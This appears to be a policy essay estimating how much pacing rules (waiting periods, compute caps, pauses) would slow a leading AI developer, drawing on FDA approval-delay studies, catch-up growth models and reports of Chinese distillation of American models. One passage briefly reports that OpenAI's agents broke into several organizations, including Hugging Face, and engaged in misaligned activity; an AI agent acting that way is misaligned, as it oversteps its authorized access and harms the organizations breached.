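AI Futures Project has simulated the effect of a waiting period, using a model in which AI research progress depends on computing power and on the work of both human and AI researchers. Better AI systems speed up research, which produces better systems. A waiting period weakens this feedback by making researchers rely on older systems. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

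In November, Anthropic said that it would try a 14-day waiting period for each model that advances the frontier. Lifland projects that if the company kept this up throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly automates its own development, the two milestones would come about two and four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model as Lifland and found that superintelligence, a later milestone, would be delayed by 126 days with a 60-day wait and 37 days with a 14-day wait. These results agree well with Lifland's, but this is weak evidence because both come from the same model.

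The delays are small because the previous model is usually only slightly worse. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's estimates that progress at Anthropic was already about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. If the previous model would have made it 1.5 times as fast, Anthropic would lose about seven days of progress by relying on that model for 60 days. The loss is larger when each new model is much better at research than the last, and it accumulates over many models, so the wait delays later milestones more than earlier ones.

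Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that a 14-day wait achieves very little even over six further generations of Claude. Six such waits add up to 12 weeks, and Lifland puts the delay at only four weeks because research continues during the wait. Gould and Bostock likewise point out that Amodei hoped pacing would add a year or two, and even the 60-day version would fall far short of that. But a rule that does disappointingly little for safety also takes correspondingly little off the lead. The 14-day wait would use up about a third of a 93-day lead by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. The 60-to-90-day version would more than use up that lead, and would use up much or all of a four-to-eight-month lead.

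All of these figures are uncertain. Lifland describes the delays as medians of wide distributions. The simulation also assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, while Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models. The underlying forecast has also changed quickly. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved the likely arrival of AI that could replace a company's human researchers forward to 2027, partly because of METR's estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the forecasters warned that their modeling might contain errors. If AI accelerates research less than they expect, a waiting period will slow the leader less.

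Delaying a single training run appears to slow the leader much less. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had put off training its next model. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, gives the delay as at least six weeks of pretraining, from November to January. In Lifland's simulation, this delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Experiments continue during those six weeks, and the postponed run can use any better methods they produce.

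### Caps on research compute

A cap on research compute limits the experiments themselves, so it slows a developer immediately. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. Reallocation would cut the research share to 19%, raise the customer share to 51%, and leave more for safety work. The company could still earn money from the chips, and might earn more. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research, by about a year.

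A cut from 64% to 15% leaves the capped company with less than a quarter of its research compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of pacing rules, assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. Under that assumption, the company does research at slightly less than half its former speed.

A cap set as a fixed share also has less effect as companies add chips. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a company that fell to 15% would regain its old amount of research compute after about a year. It could then follow its original path roughly a year late, or somewhat less because of the progress it made in the meantime. On these assumptions, the total delay stays below about 13 months no matter how long the cap lasts. This is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate and would erase the American lead on any current measure.

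Limiting the growth of compute has a more lasting effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. After two years, a developer would have made only the progress it could otherwise have made in one, and the delay would keep growing. This result assumes that better software alone can't set off runaway progress.

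Requiring minimum shares of compute for other uses can work like a cap on capability research, but only if it leaves less compute for that research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) shows that extra safety compute delays new capabilities if it is taken from capability research, but not if it is taken from customers. A requirement to use 25% of compute for safety might therefore slow the leader very little. In August, AI Futures Project suggested combining 25% for safety with 70% for outside customers, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

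Caps and waiting periods also slow developers at different times. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, recommend combining them, because a cap takes effect immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the longer term. AI Futures Project would prefer most of the slowdown to come late, when AI is more dangerous and more useful for safety research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) warns that if the leader slows late, the follower can catch up when both have very capable systems. Compute minimums spread the delay more evenly.

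California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 8, would from April 2027 impose both a cap and a waiting period on developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. The bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it could "quite optimistically" cause a delay of about a year. But developers could avoid much of that delay by using smaller models, because the bill exempts those trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. A new model below that threshold may already be better at research than the older, larger ones that the waiting period would permit.

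### A full pause

Even a full pause may delay the leader by less time than the pause lasts. AI Futures Project's simplest version of a pause would require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. They could not train frontier models, but they could prepare data in advance, and their staff could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

If companies keep adding chips during a pause, they can move faster afterward. In Gan's scenario, the takeoff from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything lasts 18 months at full speed. If a developer paused for the first 12 months, its compute would quadruple and its research would restart at twice the original speed. The takeoff would then last a little over 11 months, so the developer would finish about five months late instead of twelve. This depends on companies buying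 chips as fast as before, which they might not do if they couldn't use them for research.

A rival could still catch up during the pause, when the leader is furthest behind its original path. Gan therefore sets a deadline for every level of capability, not only the last, and allows 12 months of delay, in line with the AI Futures Project's estimate of China's catch-up time. Of the versions of this policy that Gan considers, customers lose the least when the developer puts all its compute into safety research for 7.5 months and then follows its original schedule late. They lose 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years. This result assumes that safety research is as productive as in Gan's main scenario, but nobody has measured how productive it is.

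### Whether checks prevent setbacks

These estimates assume that a developer would advance without interruption if it were not regulated. Parrack argues that this assumption overstates how much pacing slows a developer. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. The Hugging Face incident was one of several break-ins by OpenAI's agents, and the company has since notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might not slow a developer if it avoided such failures.

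This is plausible for the lighter checks. A one-month test that runs alongside other work causes no net delay if it prevents one month of setbacks. In the earlier example, a test that stops all other work would have to prevent 4.8 months of setbacks every two years, and a 15% cap might have to prevent about a year's worth. The time OpenAI reportedly lost may not be enough to justify either on grounds of speed. A check also might not have saved all of that time. OpenAI cancelled the release because of safety concerns, and it might have done the same if a compulsory test had found the same problems. The test would save time only if it found them earlier or prevented an accident that required a longer stop.

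But if checks made developers faster, companies should want to adopt them without a law. *Who Can Say No?* gives the usual explanation for why they don't: a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier while its rivals continue. This explanation works only if the pause takes more time than it saves, because a company that got ahead by being careful wouldn't need its rivals to be careful too.

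Parrack's argument may hold for the country even when it fails for a single company. After a serious accident, the government might restrict every developer, including those not involved. A company deciding how much to test has little reason to count the time its competitors would lose. Companies may also accept a risk of long setbacks because they have staked so much on being first. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. The harm to organizations that AI agents break into is another reason to require checks, but preventing it doesn't make the leader faster.

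Companies' voluntary measures suggest that light checks do little commercial harm but heavy ones do more. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the 14-day waiting period and the training delay, Parekh notes, so investors do not seem to have expected much harm. Yet Amodei says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, which suggests that the commercial benefits of caution do not usually make up for the losses. Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait on its own, but it wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on its competitors as well.

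## Approval delays in medicines and medical devices

A company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new medicine or a high-risk medical device in the United States. This requirement is much stricter than any AI law now in force, and economists have had decades to measure its effects. Some have studied whether the first company to bring out a new kind of product waits longer for approval than those that follow, and others have compared strict countries with lenient ones.

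### The first device of its kind

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first device of a new kind spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in FDA review than a later one. An earlier version, in Stern's 2014 dissertation, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, covers 847 high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, whose makers applied for approval between 1977 and 2007. The devices fall into 249 product codes, which the FDA assigns by design and use. Stern compared the first device in each code with the next one whose maker applied after the FDA had approved the first.

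Only the first device had a significant delay, but among 693 new drugs, reviews took about 2% longer for each later place in the order of applications. Drug applications have much the same contents, and companies normally test drugs in three standard phases of trials, so reviewers know what to ask for even when the drug is new. Devices range from pacemakers to breast implants, and their trials vary just as widely.

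Stern found little evidence that the first device in a new product code waits longer because reviewers need time to understand an unfamiliar technology. The FDA sometimes opens a new code for a technology it already knows. For example, it approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984, and from 1997 it put some later designs under new codes. In a smaller sample of heart devices, the first device in a new code waited five to seven months longer even after Stern accounted for whether the FDA had reviewed the technology before. Being the first device to use a technology had no measurable effect of its own.

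Stern attributes much of the delay to uncertainty about the application. The company doesn't know which data to submit, and the regulator hasn't decided how to judge the data. In 2002, Acorn Cardiovascular believed it was close to approval for a device that shrinks enlarged hearts. The FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

When the FDA published its criteria for nine kinds of device, review times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. It published the criteria for drug-coated stents, which hold arteries open, only after it had received five applications and approved four. This part of the evidence is more limited, because only 15 devices in Stern's before-and-after comparison came after the guidance. The FDA issued the guidance between 2008 and 2010, so the comparison may also miss slow applications that were still waiting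 for a decision.

The delay may affect which companies choose to go first. Stern estimates that it costs a pioneer at least $6.7 million, about 7% of the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Privately held companies with revenues under $500 million made 14% of follow-on devices but only 7% of truly new ones, according to Fierce Biotech's *Study: Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage due to FDA regs*. Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* found that looser device rules increased the quantity and quality of new technologies, especially among smaller and less experienced companies, with no rise in severe adverse events. This makes it more likely that regulation was one reason small companies avoided new kinds of device, though other factors, such as the cost of research, might also have contributed.

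### When the second company is foreign

The FDA reviews foreign devices as well as American ones, so the extra wait falls on whichever company is first with a new kind of device. If American companies are usually first, they usually do the work of finding out what the regulator requires, and foreign followers benefit from that work. Published criteria are as useful to a company in Shenzhen as to one in Minneapolis. The review therefore creates a spillover, in addition to whatever followers learn from the product.

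In Stern's main comparison, the pioneer's longer review shortened its lead but left most of it intact. The average pioneer had the market to itself for 3.8 years, and might have had about 4.4 years without the extra 7.2-month wait. Follow-on companies could not overtake the pioneer during review because they applied only after it had been approved. If a foreign company instead applied six months after an American pioneer, a review 7.2 months shorter would be enough to bring its device to the American market first.

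The foreign company may also gain at home, where its own regulator can approve the device while the American pioneer is still waiting for the FDA. But if the foreign company is the first to apply in the United States, it faces the delay there. Such a rule disadvantages a country only to the extent that its companies are usually the first to apply.

Regulators can reduce the pioneer's disadvantage without lowering their standards. In Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, Stern suggests that companies work with the FDA early in development, so that the agency has criteria ready before anyone applies. The White House, by contrast, has kept its framework for testing AI models secret. Developers can't prepare for tests they don't know about, and the leading developers will usually face a new test first.

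### The American drug law of 1962

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments to US drug law. Companies already had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. The amendments required them to prove that it also worked, gave the agency control over trials in people, and removed the time limit on its decisions.

New drugs became much rarer after the 1962 amendments. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs based on a compound not previously on the market) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) used the pre-1962 relationship between the number of new drugs, the volume of prescriptions and spending on doctors to estimate what would have happened without the amendments. He predicted about 41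 new drugs a year after 1962 and attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments. He calculated that they cost patients as much as a 5–10% tax on drug purchases would have, not counting any effects on safety.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) that Peltzman's model considers only the demand for drugs, so anything else that made new drugs scarcer after 1962 counts as an effect of the law. Companies may have used up the easier discoveries of the 1950s. Thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the law, and advances in toxicology made thorough testing more expensive. The decline also began before the law. New drugs fell from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before it passed, although Peltzman's model attributes that fall to weaker demand.

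Drugs introduced between 1957 and 1961 accounted for 20% of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, compared with 5.5% for drugs introduced between 1967 and 1971. These figures make it hard to believe the FDA's defense that the number of important new drugs had barely changed.

Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison to separate the effect of the law from these other causes. British companies had access to the same science and had been through the same scandal, but faced looser rules. In 1963 a British committee began reviewing the safety of new drugs, but companies did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced at home per $100 million of research spending, in 1963 dollars.

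| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 23.2 | 40.8 |
| 1962–66 | 5.4 | 23.2 |
| 1966–70 | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| 1970–74 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would otherwise have declined at the British rate, the amendments made each new drug 1.8 to 2.3 times as expensive to develop, which explains more than a third of the total increase in cost. The amendments therefore had a large effect but were probably not the whole cause, although Peltzman had concluded that they were. The early British figures cover only two years, so the starting point is uncertain. But after Britain tightened its own law in 1971, productivity fell by more than half there and by about a quarter in the United States, which also suggests that the rules mattered.

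Britain was also partly exposed to American law. American companies supplied many of the drugs sold there, and British companies that hoped to sell in the United States had to plan for the FDA's requirements. Grabowski and colleagues therefore expected "echo" effects in Britain, and Peltzman made the same point. If the American law also reduced British productivity, the comparison understates how much it slowed the American industry, and Britain did not get the full benefit of that slowdown.

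Britain nevertheless gained ground on this measure, as its research went from less than twice as productive as American research in 1960–61 to almost four times as productive by the late 1960s. American patients sometimes had to wait longer for new treatments. The FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones continued to appear in Britain, according to *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors deregulation. But American companies remained among the strongest in the world for decades afterward. They had a very large home market, and foreign companies had to meet the FDA's standards to sell in it.

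### Britain and France

Lacy Glenn Thomas, one of the three economists behind the 1978 comparison, later argued in *Implicit Industrial Policy* (1994) that strict regulation had helped Britain. The paper compared Britain with France, which approved drugs more leniently and used its price controls to favor domestic producers. French companies could survive on minor variations of existing drugs, which sold mainly in France. Britain's stricter review drove out weaker products and companies, and the remaining companies concentrated on drugs they could sell worldwide.

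This is compatible with the earlier results, because Britain was more lenient than the United States but stricter than France. The studies also looked at different outcomes, since the 1978 comparison measured new drugs per dollar of research, while Thomas was interested in how well companies competed internationally. A strict rule can reduce the number of new drugs and still leave a country with stronger companies, if most of the drugs it prevents would never have sold abroad.

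It is harder to tell how much of Britain's success was due to strict review. British price rules rewarded companies for doing research, while France kept prices low. Britain was also more welcoming to foreign drug companies, which put competitive pressure on domestic ones. With only two countries to compare, it is almost impossible to separate these influences from the effect of strict review. *Impact of Regulatory Changes on Innovations in the Medical Device Industry*, a recent commentary, says that regulation had a positive influence on British drug innovation, but that direct causality is difficult to detect. Thomas's argument is good evidence that companies can succeed internationally under strict approval, but weaker evidence that strict approval causes their success.

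### China's rise in drug development

China is a more recent example of a follower catching up. In 2025, 827 drug candidates from Chinese companies entered human trials for the first time, 47.4% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China to the fore in global pharma's hunt for new drugs* (2026). Most drugs that reach this stage never go on sale.

Foreign companies are buying rights to many of these drugs, usually to develop and sell them outside China. Such deals were worth about $130 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, almost as much as in the whole of 2025. AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Bristol Myers Squibb have each committed more than $16 billion to Chinese partners since the start of 2025, as Fidler reported in *Drugs from China are reshaping biotech. Track the licensing deals here*. Chinese companies' purchases of rights to foreign drugs are expected to total little more than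 $2 billion in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Drugmakers' Potential In-Licensing Deals to Likely Double to Over USD2 Billion* (2026).

The deal totals overstate how much money changes hands because they include payments that depend on a drug's success. Bayer agreed to pay the Chinese company Hansoh $150 million upfront for a cancer drug and up to $3.1 billion more if certain targets are met, so less than 5% of the deal's maximum value is guaranteed.

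China has come much closer to the leaders in finding promising drugs than in turning them into global products. Chinese companies are still weak at running international trials and selling their drugs abroad, experts said in Yicai Global's *Chinese Innovative Drugs' Int'l Growth, Marketing Still Need Progress* (2026). The government wants at least five Chinese medicines to have annual sales above $1 billion by 2030. By comparison, nearly 70 of the world's best-selling drugs will lose patent protection between 2025 and 2030.

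Until 2015, China's own rules were a serious obstacle. Its regulator had a backlog of about 20,000 applications, and companies waited an average of 501 days for permission to begin human trials. The Economist reported in 2025 that reforms had cut the wait to 87 days. In the United States, a company can normally start a trial 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA objects.

The Chinese government began the reforms in 2015. The regulator hired many more reviewers and gave priority to important drugs. It also told companies to check the trial data in their pending applications, and they withdrew most of those applications rather than risk an inspection. Officials stopped treating a drug as new just because nobody had sold it in China before. In 2017, the regulator joined the International Council for Harmonisation, through which American, European and Japanese authorities had agreed on common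 standards for drug trials and applications. From 2018, companies could start a trial if the regulator had not objected within 60 working days.

Some people attribute China's rise to looser rules in the early stages of development. Doctors at Chinese hospitals can start small trials with local approval, without asking the national drug regulator, and companies use the results to decide quickly which drugs to pursue. Chen Chunlin, chairman of the research company Medicilon, told Xinhua that Chinese partners could shorten development at a competitive cost. China is strong in first trials but relatively weak in global sales, which fits this explanation.

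But most of the reforms brought China's rules closer to those of the leading countries. The US already let trials begin unless the regulator objected, and China's limit of 60 working days is still longer than the FDA's 30 days. Shortening the 501-day wait mainly removed a disadvantage, since American companies had never faced that delay, and China also made its requirements for data and for new drugs stricter. Looser rules for hospital trials, however, may have given Chinese companies an advantage over American ones.

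Common standards also explain the licensing deals better. A company like Bayer will pay for a Chinese drug only if it trusts the early results and expects to be able to use them elsewhere. Even then, foreign regulators may want more evidence. In 2022, FDA advisers voted 14 to 1 that sintilimab, a cancer drug from the Chinese company Innovent and its American partner Eli Lilly, needed further trials before approval, because the main trial had taken place only in China.

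Both explanations are probably partly right, with fast early trials increasing the number of candidates and common standards making them easier to sell abroad. In the same period, scientists also returned from the United States, investors put more money into Chinese biotechnology, and annual sales of drugs whose prices the public insurer negotiates quadrupled in five years. The United States did not introduce a major new delay before human trials during this time. China's rise is therefore evidence that a follower can gain by improving its own rules, but it is little evidence of what happens when a leader adds new ones.

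Chinese companies still depend on foreign markets to earn a full return from this work. *Record Chinese biotech out-licensing meets rising US scrutiny* (Li, 2026) reported that the growth in licensing deals had increased national security concerns in Washington. The US government could restrict these deals even if Chinese trials met international standards.

### What carries over to AI

Stern's results are most relevant to AI if models must pass outside tests before release, as Amodei proposed in June. The first model with a dangerous new ability might have to wait while evaluators decided how to test it and what result was acceptable. Developers that reached the same ability later, including Chinese ones, could prepare for an existing test. Laws that only require developers to publish their own safety plans put the first developer at less of a disadvantage, because no official has to approve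 the model.

A delay as long as the one Stern measured would matter much more in AI. That delay was 7.2 months, which is short compared with the 3.8 years a pioneer had alone on the market, but more than twice the 93-day lag that Raschka measured. But AI tests should be much shorter than device trials. Rising and Moscovitch (2015), in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, found that the main trials of 27 innovative devices lasted a median of three years. Device researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients, whereas many tests of an AI model take only days or weeks. An AI developer may also be able to use an untested model to help build the next one, which a device maker can't do with an unapproved device.

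Patents protect medical pioneers in a way that has no close equivalent in AI. Competitors can read about a new drug but can't sell a copy until its patent expires. An AI developer can't stop a follower from reaching the same capability by another method, and it has trouble stopping distillation. Long reviews use up part of a patent's life, but governments can restore some of it. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, cites a model in which up to three more years of protection for the highest-risk devices would increase development effort for the European market by about 13%. Governments have no comparable way to compensate an AI developer for a delay.

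Approval also helps medical companies win customers, because doctors, hospitals and insurers rely on it. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) compared devices in the United States and Europe and found signs that stricter American testing produced valuable information about quality. They estimated that American requirements were close to the level that most benefits buyers and sellers combined, even after accounting for delay, and that Europe would benefit from more testing.

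Chinese drug companies therefore had a commercial reason to adopt the leaders' standards. Chinese AI developers have much less reason, since businesses already use their open-weight models without official approval. That could change if large customers such as banks, hospitals and governments insisted on models that had passed recognized tests. Developers in both countries would then have to pass the tests to win these customers, and the leaders would get access to these customers in return for the delay.

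## How the follower's progress depends on the leader's

If Chinese developers kept their present pace while American developers slowed down, the American lead would shrink by the full amount of the slowdown. But Chinese developers get some of their pace from American work, so they would probably slow down too. How much they would slow down depends on how fast they could advance by themselves and how much they gain from having someone ahead of them.

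### The catch-up equation

Economists who study growth have an equation for this. In 1966, Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed that a country behind the technological leader advances faster the further behind it is, because it has more to adopt. Benhabib and Spiegel (1994) extended the model to include technology that the follower develops itself. In simplified form:

growth rate of *A* = *h* + *c*(*T*/*A* − 1)

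*T* is the leader's level of technology and *A* is the follower's. The home-grown rate, *h*, is how fast the follower would advance if it had nobody to learn from, and *c* is the strength of spillovers. Spillovers add 0.4*c* to the follower's growth if the leader is 40% ahead (*T*/*A* = 1.4), and nothing if the two are level.

Suppose *h* is 0.4 a year, *c* is 1.5 and the leader grows at a continuous rate of 1.0 a year, which multiplies its level by about 2.7 annually. A follower far behind grows faster than the leader and one close behind grows more slowly, so the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, *T*/*A*, settles where both grow at the same rate. Setting 0.4 + 1.5(*T*/*A* − 1) = 1.0 gives *T*/*A* = 1.4. The leader takes ln(1.4)/1.0 = 0.34 years to grow by 40%, so the follower's lag is about 4 months.

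Now suppose a check slows the leader's growth to 0.7 a year. The follower catches up a little, but both countries are below the levels they would have reached without the check, by 26% for the leader and 16% for the follower after one year. Eventually the follower's growth slows to 0.7 a year too, and the ratio settles at 1.2, with a lag of ln(1.2)/0.7 = 0.26 years, or about 3.1 months.

If the leader halts completely, the follower catches up in about 6.3 months. Its growth falls from 1.0 to 0.4 a year over that period because the spillovers it receives from the leader shrink as the gap closes. If its growth stayed at 1.0, it would catch up in 4 months. If spillovers ended on the day of the halt, it would need about 10 months.

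The follower overtakes the leader only if *h* is greater than the leader's new growth rate, because the follower is advancing at *h* alone when it draws level. In the example, the leader stays ahead indefinitely if it slows to 0.7, but not if it slows to 0.3. In general, the ratio settles at 1 + (*r* − *h*)/*c*, where *r* is the leader's growth rate. This is above 1 whenever *r* exceeds *h*, so strong spillovers bring the follower closer to the leader but can't take it past.

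The equation may overestimate the growth of followers that are very far behind. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib, 2003) compared it with a version in which a poorly equipped country can grow more slowly than the leader, and data from 1960 to 1995 supported that version. In that version, spillovers can never add more than *c* to the follower's growth, so if the leader grows faster than *h* + *c*, the gap keeps widening. Something similar could happen in AI if a follower had too few chips to use what it learned. The rule about overtaking stays the same, because spillovers still vanish when the two countries are level.

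### Why the present lag is not enough

Countries that are equally far behind today could respond very differently if the leader slows down. The three followers below are all 4 months behind a leader that grows at 1.0 a year.

| Follower | *h* | *c* | Lag if the leader slows to 0.7 | Time to draw level if the leader halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only copies | 0 | 2.5 | 4.2 months | Never quite |
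| Copies and innovates | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.1 months | 6.3 months |
| Mostly innovates | 0.8 | 0.5 | None: it overtakes after 23 months | 4.5 months |

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make this point about pacing. They want American companies to slow down together even if China refuses to join, and so they want to know what the gap would look like after the slowdown. Today's lag doesn't reveal that, because it combines what Chinese developers can do alone with what they get from the United States.

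A steady lag doesn't show how the follower's progress depends on the leader's. All three followers in the table have a steady lag until the leader slows down, and two countries that never learned anything from each other would also have one if they advanced at the same speed. So if Chinese models stay a few months behind American ones year after year, that isn't enough to conclude that Chinese developers wait for each American model and copy it.

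The leader can also change *c*, the strength of spillovers. In the main example, a leader that slowed to 0.7 could keep its 40% advantage by halving *c* from 1.5 to 0.75. The lag would then rise from 4 months to 5.8, because a slower leader takes longer to cover the same distance. tilmanr and Schaeffer give particular attention to distillation because this kind of spillover plausibly contributes a lot to Chinese capabilities, and American companies and officials can act to limit it.

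### American inputs that would not dry up

Schaeffer and tilmanr divide Chinese AI capability into a part based on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes distillation, smuggled chips, training material bought from American suppliers, espionage, researchers who return from the United States, and Chinese engineers' use of American models in their work.

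Only some of this belongs in *c*. A smuggled chip works just as fast if American AI research stops, so it adds to *h*. So does the general experience of a researcher who moved back to China years ago. Distillation belongs in *c*, because Chinese developers can learn more from each new American model than from the last one. If American progress stopped, they could go on training with existing models, but they would gain less and less from them.

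Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to separate a Chinese model's reliance on American technology from its reliance on progress in American models. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Chris McGuire said the White House had accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from American developers. If both accusations are true, K3 relied heavily on American technology, but weaker American models would have made only the data worse. An estimate based on all of a Chinese model's American inputs could therefore greatly overstate how much China would slow down if American models improved more slowly.

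### How much Chinese developers distill

Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies using it on American models without permission. Toner (2026) told the Senate in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all regarded this as a breach of their terms of service, and so of contract.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By October, the total that Anthropic had attributed to four Chinese companies was at least 44.8 million, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank. Alibaba accounted for at least 28.8 million, generated in about six weeks from late April, MiniMax for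 at least 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's allegations and that they cover different periods.

Chinese developers can use answers from American models at several stages of training, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). A stronger model can write new training examples, show its reasoning step by step, or remove errors from existing data. It can also grade another model's attempts, which is necessary when that model learns by trial and error. Checking a sum is easy, but checking that a large program was correctly translated into another programming language requires a very capable model. This work runs on American computers, which leaves Chinese developers more of their own scarce compute for other uses.

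The amount of text appears large enough to matter. CNAS cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process. DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune its R1 model on worked examples, so even a third of the lower estimate would be almost eight times as much.

MiniMax's behavior suggests that newer American models are more useful to it than older ones. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within a day. This is what one would expect if spillovers depend on the size of the gap, as they do in the catch-up equation.

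Several other sources describe distillation as central to Chinese progress. In September, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies called it the "critical core" of Chinese companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) draws on Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and judges that the technique has become essential to the rise of Chinese models. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

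CNAS also argues that companies this competent would not spend so much on distillation unless it worked. That is good evidence that distillation helps, but not that it helps a lot, because a developer with limited compute would welcome even a 10% saving. The American companies and agencies making the accusations also have reasons to emphasize distillation, since doing so supports the case for tighter controls and implies that Chinese rivals could not have done as well honestly. A commentary from Fudan University describes the dispute as a sign of American unease about China's advances, especially its open-source models.

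The timing of the convergence doesn't settle whether it depended on distillation. By SCSP's approximate figures, the American lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests, fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. It then grew to about 9 points by November 2025. Most of the convergence came more than a year before Anthropic's first disclosure, but earlier distillation may have gone unreported. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* mentions reports, soon after R1 came out, that OpenAI had found evidence against DeepSeek. SCSP cautions that convergence does not establish causation, because test scores can't show whether gains came from Chinese engineering or from distillation.

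### How much a model's answers transfer

Experiments with public models give a rough idea of what distillation can achieve. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines DeepSeek's use of R1's outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The saving in pretraining compute was several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but only several-fold on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

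The smaller models also lost more on science than on mathematics. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, a mathematics test, and 71.5% on GPQA, a science test. The largest distilled model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94.3% and 62.1%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 83.9% and 33.8%. A developer can therefore make a small model look close to the frontier by choosing the right test, even though it lacks much of the larger model's ability.

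Distillation's savings across a wide range of abilities are harder to measure. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training data. Distillation was only one of the methods behind that result, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation saved for that model. The essay concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. At the time, Anthropic was spending more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

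A several-fold saving would still be worth a lot of time. Scott Alexander equated a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a threefold saving is worth about 6 to 11 months, so if China is now four to eight months behind, it would be roughly 10 to 19 months behind without distillation. This assumes the saving applies to everything a developer does, but it may apply mainly to the later stages of training.

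The result is close to Anthropic's estimate, in an essay on AI leadership in 2028, that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and evasion of chip export controls. Anthropic's figure also covers chips, and the company would benefit from weaker Chinese competition. But even the low end of either estimate implies that China's current closeness to the United States depends in large part on American inputs.

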